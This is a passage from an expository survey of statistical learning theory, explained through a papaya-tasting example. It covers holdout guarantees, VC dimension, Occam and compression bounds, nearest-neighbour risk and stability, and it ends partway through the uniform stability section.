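# A learner's dependence on its training sample, and what training error and fresh data can certify about true risk

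## Training error, true risk and what fresh data certify

Statistical learning theory studies how procedures find prediction rules in data and how well those rules work on new cases. Because a procedure chooses its rule by looking at a set of examples, the rule tends to perform better on those examples than on others. A spam filter may correctly sort every message used to build it and still misfile much of tomorrow's mail. The more strongly the rule depends on the examples, the larger this gap can be. Since the 1960s, theorists have measured that dependence in several ways, including the number of rules the procedure could have returned, the effect of changing one example, and the amount of information the rule retains about the examples.

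Scoring the finished rule on examples that had no influence on it avoids the difficulty. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writes that machine learning "turns on one simple trick", the split of the data into a part for training and a part for testing. This split comes with an exact guarantee, which needs only a few definitions to state.

### Definitions

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the setting with papayas. A newcomer to a Pacific island has never eaten one and wants to tell, from colour and softness alone, whether a papaya in the market will taste good. She buys some, notes each one's colour and softness, and tastes it. Each papaya gives her one *example*, made up of an input (colour and softness) and a label (tasty or not). Her *sample* is the list of all n examples.

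A *distribution* gives the probability that a papaya on this island has any particular combination of colour, softness and taste. She does not know this distribution, but the usual assumption is that her examples are *independent draws* from it, meaning that every fruit comes from the same distribution and the outcome of one draw does not change the probabilities for the next. If she bought the whole basket from a single tree, the assumption would probably fail.

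A *learner* is a training procedure that takes a sample and returns a model. A *model* is a fixed function that gives a prediction for every possible input. Some learners also use random numbers, so two runs on the same sample can return different models. A *loss* scores a single prediction. For yes-or-no questions, the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so an average loss is an error rate.

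The *true risk* of a model is its expected loss on a new example from the distribution that produced the data. Its *training error* is its average loss on the n examples that went into training it. The *generalization gap* is the difference:

generalization gap = true risk − training error

We can compute the training error from the sample, but not the true risk, which depends on the unknown distribution. By definition, the true risk equals the training error plus the gap. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, average both sides of this equation over all the samples a learner might receive. They conclude that a good learner needs both the training error and the gap to be small, but that reducing one often increases the other. The *excess risk* is the true risk minus the lowest risk attainable in the problem. If taste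 were partly random, even the best rule would sometimes be wrong, and the excess risk excludes that unavoidable error.

Authors use "generalization error" in two senses. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use it for true risk, while Xu and Raginsky use it for the gap between true risk and training error. A model can have a small gap and a high true risk, so readers have to check which sense an author intends.

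### Two extreme learners

Suppose that half of the island's papayas are tasty, and that the newcomer's instruments are so fine that no two fruits ever give the same reading. She could use a learner that stores every training example in a table. The model it returns gives the stored label if a papaya's reading is in the table, and otherwise answers "no". Its training error is always zero, since every training example is in the table. But a new papaya has no chance of matching a stored reading, so the model answers "no" to practically every new papaya and is wrong about the tasty half. Its true risk is therefore 50%, as is the gap between its true risk and its training error, and ten million more training papayas would not improve either figure.

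The result depends on both suppositions. If only one papaya in ten were tasty, the same table would have a true risk of 10%, because most papayas would not be tasty. If readings repeated and determined taste, the table would be right about every repeated reading it held. A polynomial that predicts "yes" wherever its value is at least zero can make exactly the same predictions as the table, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David ask readers to show as an exercise. A learner that looks for the polynomial with the lowest training error, with no cap on the degree, may return this one.

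At the other extreme is a learner that ignores its sample and always returns the same model, say the one that answers "no" to every papaya. Its training error will be about 50%, varying with the fruits in the basket, and averages exactly 50% over all possible baskets, which is also the true risk. The average gap between training error and true risk is therefore zero, but the learner is useless. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, makes the same point about a fixed classifier, which "generalizes perfectly" but fits neither the training data nor the test data.

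The two models are nearly the same function. They disagree only on the tasty papayas in the table, a finite list of readings that will never come up again, so their true risks are identical. Yet one has a training error of zero and the other a training error of about one half, and only the second figure is a useful forecast of true risk. Low dependence on the sample makes training error a reliable estimate of true risk, but that error can still be high.

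A large gap between training error and true risk is not a fault in itself. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* points out that the best predictive models in deep learning often do far better on their training data than on held-out data. A user of the model cares about its true risk, and the gap matters when training error is the only evidence about that risk.

### Why training error is biased and a holdout is not

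The bias comes from selection. Suppose 1,000 rules each label papayas by tossing a coin, so each has a true risk of 50%. On a sample of 20 papayas, a given rule has about a 0.6% chance of labeling 16 or more correctly, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is 99.7%. A learner that picks the rule with the best record will therefore almost always return one with a training error of 20% or less. On 20 new papayas, the same rule would label ten correctly on average.

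Empirical risk minimization returns the rule with the lowest training error in some collection, and that training error is on average no higher than the rule's true risk. Call the rule with the lowest true risk in the collection the best rule. On any sample, the chosen rule's training error is no higher than the best rule's. The best rule does not depend on the sample, so its training error, averaged over samples, equals its true risk. The chosen rule's training error is therefore on average no higher than the lowest true risk in the collection, and its own true risk can never be lower than that. Xu and Raginsky use the first half of this argument. Other learners need not satisfy the inequality, but their training errors are usually biased too, because the model still depends on the examples used to score it.

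A *holdout* is data set aside from training to estimate true risk. It is *fresh* if its examples come from the same distribution as the training data and had no influence on the model. Lecture slides from Université Paris-Saclay suggest thinking of the training sample as "frozen", which makes the model one definite function. Its loss on each fresh example is then a coin toss that comes up "wrong" with probability equal to the true risk. Estimating the true risk therefore becomes the long-solved statistical problem of estimating a coin's bias from n independent tosses, regardless of how the model was trained.

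The tool that gives a guarantee at any sample size is Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. In the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, it bounds the chance that a sum of independent, bounded random quantities strays far from its expected value. For the average of n losses that all lie between 0 and 1, it becomes:

P( |holdout error − true risk| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

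Let δ be the probability of a misleading result that one is willing to accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin:

t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the holdout error lies within t of the true risk. For 1,000 fresh examples and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, ln(40) is about 3.69, and the margin t is about 4.3 percentage points. If the lookup table got 508 of 1,000 fresh papayas wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its true risk would be 46.5% to 55.1%. The margin would be the same for a neural network with billions of parameters or a simple handwritten rule because, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David stress, the bound does not depend on the algorithm or the training set behind the model.

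The probability in this statement is over the random draw of the holdout. At most about one holdout in twenty will give an estimate that is off by more than the margin, and nothing in the holdout shows whether it is one of them. Raising the confidence to 99.9% widens the margin for 1,000 examples only to 6.2 points, but halving it takes four times the data, because the margin shrinks with the square root of n. A margin of one point at 95% requires about 18,400 examples by this formula. Dive into Deep Learning gives about 15,000, using the version of the inequality that bounds error in one direction only, and 10,000 using the bell-curve approximation, which is slightly less cautious. According to the same chapter, many popular benchmarks have test sets of about 10,000 examples, while thousands of papers a year present improvements of one point or less as important.

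Hoeffding's inequality holds for the lookup table's holdout error but fails badly for its training error, because it requires a rule fixed before the sample is seen. For any such rule, at least 95% of samples of 1,000 give an error rate within 4.3 points of its true risk. The other samples are misleading, but which ones depends on the rule. A learner sees the sample first and may then return a rule for which that sample is misleading. MLweb's tutorial page *My first error bound (and why it is useless)* makes this objection to applying the inequality to training error, noting that the bound is true only for a function fixed in advance. With the lookup table every sample is misleading, since each one produces its own table.

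Hoeffding's inequality requires the model to be independent of the data used to score it. Xu and Raginsky give a sample size that suffices under this condition, and for losses between 0 and 1 their formula reduces to Hoeffding's. A learner that always returns "no" meets the condition even on its own training sample, so its training error estimates its true risk as well as a holdout error would. Any other learner can meet it if it is scored on data held out from training.

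A holdout of 1,000 examples leaves the learner with 1,000 fewer to train on. The holdout need not be collected separately, since randomly splitting one sample has the same effect as drawing two. Dive into Deep Learning observes that a test set can show only after the fact that a model predicts well, and gives no reason to have expected it. Someone who wants to know before training how many examples a learner will need, or why it works at all, has to bound the gap between training error and true risk by other means.

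### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee covers only the distribution that produced the holdout. If the newcomer moves to a second island, where the papayas are a different variety, her 1,000 fresh fruits from the first island certify nothing about the market there. The same is true of next year's harvest if the weather changes the crop. Dive into Deep Learning notes that nothing follows about the new situation without an assumption about how the two distributions are related. That assumption may be mild and reasonable, but it must come from outside the holdout.

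True risk is an average, so a model with a certified error of about 2% might be wrong on 2% of every kind of papaya, or it might be right on nearly all papayas but wrong on every one of a rare variety. Anyone who cares about the rare variety needs fresh examples of it, with a separate count and margin of error.

Rare failures raise a harder problem, because a holdout may contain none of them. Suppose that a model fails at some unknown rate p and that n fresh trials turn up no failure. The chance of that happening is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the largest p that is still plausible at the 95% level, set this chance equal to 5% and solve. The answer is very nearly ln(20)/n, and since ln(20) is 2.996, the rate could be as high as about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, brought this rule to the attention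 of surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality on the strength of a limited series of operations. They recommend it for n above 30, and in the same article they credit it to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983 under the title *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

For 1,000 trials without a failure, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.3%. This is much tighter than Hoeffding's 4.3 points because Hoeffding's inequality must hold for every possible true risk, including those near 50%, where the count of errors varies most from one holdout to another. When the true risk is near zero, the count hardly varies, so an exact calculation can give a tighter limit.

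| Fresh examples | Margin around any observed error rate (Hoeffding, 95%) | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures (3/n, 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 3% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 0.003% |

Some uses require stronger guarantees than even those in the right-hand column. A model that fails once in 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 fresh trials without a mistake, but would fail about 100 times in a million uses. Certifying a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials with no failures. These figures are the same however the model was trained, because the calculation does not involve the learner.

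### Three ways the dependence comes back

The learner, or the people who run it, can still affect what a holdout certifies when someone reuses the holdout, when the holdout overlaps the training data, or when the claim is about the learner but only one of its models was tested on the holdout.

A holdout is fresh only until its results influence a later choice. Scoring many models on it does little harm if all of them were finished before anyone looked at the results. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that a margin covering all k such models at once uses ln(2k/δ) in place of ln(2/δ). For 20 models and 1,000 examples, this raises the margin from 4.3 to 5.8 percentage points. Without the correction, a model can look good by chance, as in the cartoon that Hardt (2015) recalls in *The reusable holdout*, where tests of enough colours of jelly bean eventually link one of them to acne. Adaptive reuse,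 in which an analyst picks the next model in light of earlier scores, is worse because it removes the independence that Hoeffding's inequality requires. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) stress in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that this is ordinary practice.

Overlap between the training and holdout samples makes holdout error misleading even if nobody has looked at the holdout data. Dive into Deep Learning compares a student who has memorized the answers to every past exam with one who has a poor memory but picks up patterns and gets 90% of new questions right. If the exam reuses old questions, the first student gets a perfect score. Similarly, if a fifth of the holdout papayas were also in the training sample, the lookup table's holdout error would fall from 50% to about 40%, and with complete overlap it would fall to zero, while its true risk would stay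 the same.

The last limit is that the holdout error of one fitted model doesn't measure how well the learner performs on average. A paper may claim that logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no prediction, performs well on some problem, and support this with the holdout error of one model trained on one sample. A holdout of reasonable size gives a good estimate of that model's risk, but it doesn't show how a model trained on a different sample would have performed. The learner's risk is the average over all the samples it might have received. Luo and Barber (2024) distinguish these two risks in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*. They prove that a test which can only run the learner and inspect the results cannot reliably assess the learner's risk unless the available data are many times larger than the training sample size being studied.

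## 1960s to 1980s: bounding the gap by the rules a learner can choose from

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, points out that for some natural pairings of learner and problem, training on the holdout examples as well would have reduced the true risk from 50% to zero. In such cases, a guarantee has to come from the training sample itself.

The oldest way to bound the gap between training error and true risk is to limit which rules the learner can return, without limiting how it uses the sample. The learner must choose from a collection of rules fixed before anyone sees the data. If the training error of every rule in the collection is close to that rule's true risk, the same is true of whichever rule the learner picks, however it picks. This property of a collection is called *uniform convergence*.

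### A finite list of rules

Suppose the papaya buyer writes down M rules before she goes to market. Each rule is then fixed in advance, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it, and the chance that its training error misses its true risk by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). She needs all M training errors to be reliable at once. The *union bound* is the fact that the chance of at least one of several events happening is no more than the sum of their separate chances. The chance that the sample is misleading about any rule on her list is therefore at most M times 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives:

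t = √( (ln M + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's training error lies within t of its true risk. For a million rules, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, ln M is about 13.8 and ln(2/δ) about 3.7, so t is 9.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for a single rule. A billion rules would raise t only to 11 points, because t depends on M only through its logarithm. The same correction is used when scoring many finished models on one holdout, but here it applies to the training sample.

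For the 1,000 coin-tossing rules and 20 papayas, the formula gives a margin of 51 points. The winning rule's training error of 20% or less is within that margin of its true risk of 50%.

Langford shows that nobody can improve much on this kind of bound without further information about the problem. He constructs a case in which the rules make their mistakes independently. At 95% confidence, the bound may fail on at most 5% of samples, and in his case the true risk of the rule with the lowest training error reaches or exceeds the bound on at least 4.75% of them. He also notes the opposite extreme, in which all the rules on the list are the same. The margin for a single rule would then be correct, but the union bound would still use the margin for M rules. Real collections fall between these extremes, since many of their rules resemble one another.

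### Infinite collections and the VC dimension

Even a very simple collection of rules can be infinite. One example is the *thresholds*, the rules "tasty if the softness reading is at most a", one for every real number a. The formula above is useless for them because M is infinite.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, found a way to count such collections. They had drafted the results by July 1966 and announced them in a three-page note in 1968. Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, points out that the note's introduction already gives building learning algorithms as the motive. Learning machines were a popular subject at Vapnik and Chervonenkis's Moscow institute in the 1960s.

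Two rules that label every example in a sample the same way have the same training error on it. The relevant count is therefore the number of different labelings the collection can produce, which can be finite even when the collection is infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis define the *growth function* as the largest number of labelings the collection can produce on any r points. If r papayas are ordered by softness, a threshold's cutoff can fall in r + 1 places, which gives r + 1 labelings. For 1,000 papayas, that is 1,001 of the 2^1000 possible labelings. The collection of all open sets on an interval, by contrast, produces all 2^r.

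Vapnik and Chervonenkis prove that the growth function either equals 2^r for every r or is at most r^n + 1 for some fixed n. The second case holds exactly when the collection has a finite *VC dimension*, as later authors named it. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the collection can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single papaya either label, but can never call the softer of two papayas tasty and the firmer one not. Half-planes in the plane have dimension 3. The dimension is infinite if the collection can label arbitrarily many points in every way.

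The number of adjustable parameters in a class of rules is a poor guide to its VC dimension. MLweb's page *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* gives the example of rules that output the sign of a sine wave, a class with one parameter, the frequency, and infinite VC dimension.

It would be convenient to put the number of labelings in place of M and stop there, but this fails. Two thresholds that agree on the whole sample can still have different true risks, so there remain infinitely many true risks to control. Vapnik and Chervonenkis get round this with a second sample of n examples, which exists only in the proof:

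1. Suppose that some rule's training error differs from its true risk by more than ε. On a second sample, the error rate of that same rule will probably be near its true risk. So, with probability at least one half, the rule's error rates on the two samples differ by at least ε/2. (This step needs n to be at least 2/ε².)
2. It is therefore enough to bound the chance that some rule has such different error rates on the two samples. That event involves only 2n examples, on which the collection has a finite number of labelings.
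3. Given the 2n examples, chance alone decides which of them landed in the first half. For one fixed labeling, the probability that a random split divides the errors so unevenly is at most 2·exp(−ε²n/8).
4. The union bound over all the labelings, together with the factor of two from step 1, completes the proof.

Writing m(2n) for the growth function at 2n points, the result is:

P( some rule's training error is off by more than ε ) ≤ 4·m(2n)·exp(−ε²n/8)

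If the VC dimension is finite, m(2n) grows like a power of n while the exponential shrinks much faster, so the probability goes to zero whatever the distribution. The constants are poor, though. For thresholds, the margin at 95% confidence is 31 points with 1,000 examples and still 3.6 points with 100,000. If the buyer rounded her cutoff to one of a million values, the margin from the finite formula would be 9.4 points with the original 1,000 examples. The 31 points therefore come mostly from the looseness of the proof rather than the difficulty of learning thresholds.

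Vapnik and Chervonenkis also give a necessary and sufficient condition for uniform convergence under a particular distribution. The average base-2 logarithm of the number of labelings that the collection produces on a random sample of n points, divided by n, must go to zero as n grows. Uniform convergence fails when the collection can label nearly every sample in nearly every way, because this ratio then stays near one.

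### Short descriptions

The union bound allows rules to have unequal shares of δ. The buyer may give larger shares to the rules she favours, provided she fixes the shares before seeing any data and they add up to no more than δ. For a rule whose share is a fraction P of δ, ln(1/P) replaces ln M in the margin.

Langford describes a natural way to set the shares. Choose a language in which a string of bits describes each rule and in which every description marks its own end. Giving a rule of length L the fraction 2^(−L) keeps the total within δ, and the margin becomes:

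t = √( (L·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, a rule that takes 20 bits to describe has a margin of 9.4 points, and one that takes 100 bits has a margin of 19. At 1,000 bits the margin is 59 points, which is worthless. The lookup table has to store at least one bit per example for the labels, so L grows at least in proportion to n. Its margin therefore stays above 58 points however many papayas it stores, while its actual gap is 50 points.

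Blumer and colleagues showed in *Occam's razor* (1987) that any method that quickly finds a nearly shortest rule consistent with any given observations is also an efficient learner. In the version of the theorem restated in *Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017), the rule's description may lengthen with the sample size n, as long as its length grows no faster than n raised to some fixed power less than 1. Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990. If every rule in a collection can be amended with a finite list of exceptions and still belong to the collection, then whatever is learnable in that collection is learnable by finding short descriptions. The description length in their construction depended on the confidence level, and *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed that dependence.

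The bound does not depend on simplicity in any ordinary sense, so these theorems do not prove that simple explanations are more likely to be true. The buyer could pick a language that gives a complicated rule a three-bit name, and the bound would still hold. Short descriptions help because there are few of them, so one that fits a large sample is unlikely to do so by luck. A rule with a long description may still predict well, and Langford takes the looseness of the bound as a sign that there are other ways to learn convincingly. A philosophical paper, *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, remarks that key passages in the original literature could easily leave the impression that the writers saw the results as bearing on the justification of Occam's razor.

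Langford applied the bound to decision trees, describing each tree by the sequence of choices made during training, and compared it with the bound from a 20% holdout. It always gave a meaningful limit on true risk, which he says many other bounds computed from training data do not. On some of the smaller data sets it was tighter than the holdout bound.

### Rebuilding a model from a few examples

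Some learners choose a rule that depends on only a few of their examples. Suppose that a papaya is tasty exactly when its colour and softness both fall within certain ranges, so that the tasty papayas fill a rectangle on a chart. One learner draws the smallest upright rectangle around the tasty papayas in its sample. Floyd and Warmuth observe that it needs to save only the topmost, bottommost, leftmost and rightmost of these, because those four give the same rectangle without the other 996.

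Littlestone and Warmuth (1986), in *Relating Data Compression and Learnability*, turned this into a general guarantee. A *sample compression scheme* of size k picks k of the n examples in the sample, then builds a model from those k alone. The model must label all n examples correctly. They prove that any such scheme learns, whatever collection the models come from.

The proof treats the unused examples as fresh data. Settle on four positions in the sample before drawing it, say the first four. The rectangle built from papayas 1 to 4 does not depend on papayas 5 to 1,000, which therefore amount to a holdout. If its true risk is above ε, the chance that it labels all 996 of them correctly is less than (1 − ε)^996. The difficulty is that the learner chooses which four to keep after seeing everything, so its unused examples are not truly fresh. But there are only about 41 billion ways to choose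 four positions out of 1,000, and the union bound covers them all. In general:

P( true risk > ε ) < C(n, k)·(1 − ε)^(n−k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. For the rectangle and 1,000 papayas, the true risk is at most about 2.7%, with 95% confidence. Had the buyer really fixed the four positions beforehand, 996 successes in a row would have put the limit at 0.3%. The freedom to choose the four costs her a factor of nine.

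If the model makes some mistakes on the sample, the argument uses Hoeffding's inequality instead of the probability of a run of successes. For each choice of positions, the n − k unused examples estimate the true risk of the model built from the other k, and the union bound again adds ln C(n, k), which is at most k·ln n. The margin between the true risk and the error rate on the unused examples is then of order √(k·log n / n). Including the other k examples changes the error rate by at most k/n, which is smaller than this margin. With k = 4 and n = 1,000, the margin is 12 percentage points.

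The bound works better for some learners than for others. Langford found that it did not work well for support vector machines, even though they seem like an ideal case because they draw their boundary from a subset of the training examples, the support vectors. It did work for a less common method, the set covering machine.

Compression and VC dimension often give similar numbers. For upright rectangles in any number of dimensions, k equals the VC dimension, and Littlestone and Warmuth's sample sizes are about half those others had derived from the VC dimension. For half-planes, k is 2 and the VC dimension is 3. For thresholds both are 1, and k is 1 because the softest tasty papaya is enough to rebuild a consistent cutoff. But k is a number of examples, not bits, and a single softness reading may have any number of digits, so thresholds could later serve as a counterexample to information-based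 bounds.

It took much longer to settle whether a small VC dimension always allows a small compression scheme. Moran and Yehudayoff, in *Proper PAC learning is compressing*, showed that a scheme of fixed size always exists, but their size was exponential in the VC dimension d. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, reduced it to the order of d²·log² d. Floyd and Warmuth's 1995 conjecture that a size proportional to d is enough remains open. If it is true, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains, then one quantity governs, up to constant factors, both how many examples a learner needs and how many it needs to keep.

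### A learner that keeps everything

Each of these bounds needs something to be small, whether the number of rules, the number of labelings, the length of a description or the number of examples kept. The *nearest-neighbour rule*, in print before Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced their theorem, meets none of these conditions. It stores the whole sample and gives each new input the label of the closest stored one. If no two examples share an input, its training error is zero, because each training input is closest to itself. Its VC dimension is infinite, because it can reproduce any labels on any set of distinct points by storing them.

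Even so, the nearest-neighbor rule predicts well. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*, proved that, as the sample grows, its average true risk approaches a limit of at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the lowest risk any rule could attain. The limit is therefore at most twice R.

Let η be the probability that a papaya with a given reading is tasty. As the sample grows, the nearest stored papaya gets closer to the new one, and its probability of being tasty approaches η. In the limit, the two papayas' labels are independent and each is "tasty" with probability η. The rule errs when the labels differ, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η). The best possible rule predicts the likelier label at each reading, so it errs with probability r, the smaller of η and 1 − η. In terms of r, the nearest-neighbour error is 2r(1 − r). The average of r over all readings is R. The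 average of 2r(1 − r) is at most 2R(1 − R), because the average of r² is at least R², with equality when r is the same everywhere.

Cover and Hart assumed that η varies continuously almost everywhere, along with a similar condition on the distribution of the inputs. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, removed these conditions for inputs that are lists of real numbers, and credited an earlier proof to Stone. He also showed that the risk of the model built from one particular sample converges to the same limit, provided that no single reading has a positive probability. Without that condition, the risk can keep depending on which sample was drawn. For example, if every papaya gave the same reading and ties went to the first one stored, the model would always predict that papaya's label, however large the sample grew.

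If the reading determines taste, R is zero and so is the limit, and the gap between training error and true risk disappears. The lookup table holds the same data, but its true risk is still 50%. The two learners differ in what they do with a reading they have not stored.

If one label in five is wrong at random, everywhere on the chart, the best rule has a true risk of 20%. The nearest-neighbour rule has a true risk of 32%, because it errs when the new label is wrong and the stored one is right (16%) or the other way round (another 16%). Its training error is still zero. If instead 40% of the labels are wrong in one half of the readings and none are wrong in the other half, the best rule's true risk is again 20%, but the nearest-neighbour limit is 24%.

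| Learner and problem | Training error | Lowest attainable risk | True risk in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, reading determines taste, half of papayas tasty | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Nearest neighbour, reading determines taste | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbour, 40% label noise on half of the readings | 0% | 20% | 24% |
| Nearest neighbour, 20% label noise everywhere | 0% | 20% | 32% |

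The training error is the same in every row, so it cannot distinguish these cases. Because the learner has stored the sample, its error on that sample is not evidence of its true risk, even though the predictions in the second row are as good as predictions can be. A fresh holdout would tell the cases apart. For the nearest-neighbour rule, so would a *leave-one-out* estimate, which counts the stored papayas whose labels match those of their nearest neighbours among the others and needs no extra data.

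None of this contradicts the theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Uniform convergence concerns every rule in a collection, including those that, like the lookup table, fit the sample and are wrong everywhere else. A collection that can produce any labeling always contains such rules, and a statement about all its rules at once cannot distinguish them from the one a sensible learner returns. Researchers met the same difficulty on a larger scale when they tried to apply class-based bounds to neural networks.

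Unlike the bounds, the nearest-neighbour result describes only a limit and gives no sample size at which the risk gets close to it. The definition of learning that Littlestone and Warmuth use requires one sample size to be enough for every distribution and every labeling rule in the collection, and Blumer and colleagues had shown that this requires a finite VC dimension. The buyer can be sure that nearest neighbour will eventually come within a factor of two of the best rule on her island, but she cannot find out whether 1,000 examples are enough without fresh papayas or some knowledge of how taste varies with the readings.

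## 1978 to 2010: bounding the gap by the influence of one example

Bounds that depend only on the collection of rules cannot cover nearest neighbour. Yet each papaya it stores affects only its predictions for nearby readings, so replacing one leaves nearly all of the model unchanged. In the late 1970s, statisticians began to use this kind of insensitivity to prove guarantees. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) distinguishes this approach, which considers how a learner searches its space of rules, from the older theory, which considers only the size of that space. A learner is *stable* if changing one training example can change its loss only slightly.

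### The replace-one identity

An exact equation relates the influence of single examples to the gap between training error and true risk. To derive it, suppose the buyer trains on n papayas and has one spare, drawn from the same distribution. Let i be any papaya in the sample.

1. Train on the sample as it stands and score the model on papaya i. The average of this loss, over all samples and all n choices of i, is the learner's expected training error.
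2. Put the spare in papaya i's place, train again, and score the new model on papaya i. The altered sample is also a set of n independent draws, and papaya i had no influence on the model that came out of it. For that model, papaya i is fresh data, so the average loss is the learner's expected true risk.

Subtracting one average from the other gives:

expected gap = average over i of E[ loss on example i after replacing it − loss on example i with it in the sample ]

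where E stands for the average over all draws of the sample and the spare. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, prove it in a few lines. The proof needs independent draws and a bounded loss, but it assumes nothing about the learner, the collection of rules or the shape of the distribution. The result is an equality, so a learner has a large expected gap exactly when its loss on a typical example rises a lot once that example leaves the sample.

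On the island where half the papayas are tasty and readings never repeat, the lookup table has a loss of 0 on papaya i while that papaya is in the sample. Once the spare replaces it, the table has no entry for papaya i and predicts "no", which is wrong half the time. The loss therefore rises by 0.5 on average, and the gap is 50 points. Replacing an example doesn't change the learner that always predicts "no", so its expected gap is zero. Later work on label memorization applies the same comparison to one example at a time.

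The identity concerns averages, in which large errors can cancel. Suppose a learner tosses a coin and returns either the lookup table or the same table with every stored label flipped. The training error is 0% for the ordinary table and 100% for the flipped one, while both have a true risk of 50%. The expected gap is zero, yet the training error is always wrong by 50 percentage points. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that large errors cannot cancel this way for a learner whose training error is always close to the lowest available, because its training error cannot be much higher than its true risk.

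### Leaving one example out

The early results concerned the leave-one-out estimate. In general, computing it means training n times, each time leaving out a different one of the n examples and testing the resulting model on it. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, explain that the practical motive for the estimate is that statisticians rarely have extra labeled observations for testing, and would add them to the training data if they did.

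Leave-one-out error tests each example on a model trained without it, so the example is fresh for that model. But the n models differ from one another and from the finished model, and they share nearly all their data. Whether their average error is close to the finished model's true risk depends on how much one example influences the model. *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules* (Rogers and Wagner, 1978) bounds the gap for *local* rules, which predict from the k stored examples closest to the new input. For these rules, the average squared difference between leave-one-out error and true risk is at most a constant divided by n, and the constant depends only on k and the number of possible labels. Unlike Cover and Hart's limit for nearest neighbour, this bound holds at every sample size and for every distribution.

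Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules*, extended the argument to any learner that ignores the order of its examples:

E[ (leave-one-out error − true risk)² ] ≤ 1/(2n) + 3·P( removing one example changes the prediction for a new input )

For a k-nearest-neighbour rule, the probability that removing one example changes the prediction on a new input is at most k/n, because the removed example matters only if it was among the k closest to that input. With k = 1 and 1,000 papayas, the typical difference is therefore at most about 6 points. *Chebyshev's inequality*, which limits how often a quantity can be large when its average square is small, turns this into a 95% guarantee with a margin of 26 points. A holdout of 1,000 would give a margin of 4.3 points, but it would use up 1,000 papayas.

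The other 1979 paper by Devroye and Wagner gives bounds in which the chance of failure falls exponentially with n, but the constants are large. For a chart with two readings, a 10-point margin at 95% confidence would take about four million papayas by the exponential bound and 7,000 by Chebyshev's. The exponential bound needs fewer papayas only when the buyer will tolerate no more than a few failures in 100,000.

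The lookup table also passes this test. Removing one entry has no chance of changing the prediction for a new papaya, so the table's leave-one-out error must be close to its true risk of 50%, while its training error is zero. The sample can therefore be used to estimate the table's true risk through leave-one-out error, but not through training error.

### Influence elsewhere and influence at the example itself

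Bousquet and Elisseeff name the two kinds of influence in these cases. *Hypothesis stability* limits the average change in loss on a new example when one training example is removed. *Pointwise hypothesis stability* limits the average change in loss on the removed example. Good hypothesis stability makes the leave-one-out error reliable, and good pointwise stability does the same for training error.

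Nearest neighbour with one label in five wrong at random has the first property but not the second. If the buyer removes one papaya out of 1,000, the prediction for a new papaya can change only if the removed one was its nearest neighbour, which has a one in a thousand chance. The loss on the removed papaya was zero while it was in the sample. Once its label is predicted from its nearest neighbour among the others, the prediction is wrong 32% of the time in a large sample, by Cover and Hart's formula. By the replace-one identity, the gap is therefore 32 points.

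When k is larger, each papaya's label is only one of the k votes on its own prediction, and it changes the result only when the other votes are almost tied. Devroye and Wagner proved that the extra error from using the training sample shrinks like 1/√k, so for large k the training error becomes a reasonable estimate of the true risk.

Leave-one-out error can also fail where training error succeeds. In an example from their paper on potential function rules, the labels are coin tosses and the learner predicts whichever taste is more common in the whole sample. Suppose the buyer has 1,000 papayas, exactly 500 of them tasty. When she leaves out a tasty one, most of the rest are not tasty, by 500 to 499, so the prediction is wrong. The same happens whichever papaya she leaves out, so the leave-one-out error is 100%, while the training error and the true risk are both 50%. About one in forty baskets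 of 1,000 papayas has an even split, and in such a basket removing any one papaya can flip every prediction.

### Uniform stability and regularized learners

Averages over samples and examples give fairly weak guarantees for any one sample. Bousquet and Elisseeff got much stronger ones from a stricter condition. A learner has *uniform stability* β if, for every possible sample and every possible new example, removing one training example changes the loss on the new example by at most β. If losses lie between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

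true risk ≤ training error + 2β + (4nβ + M)·√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

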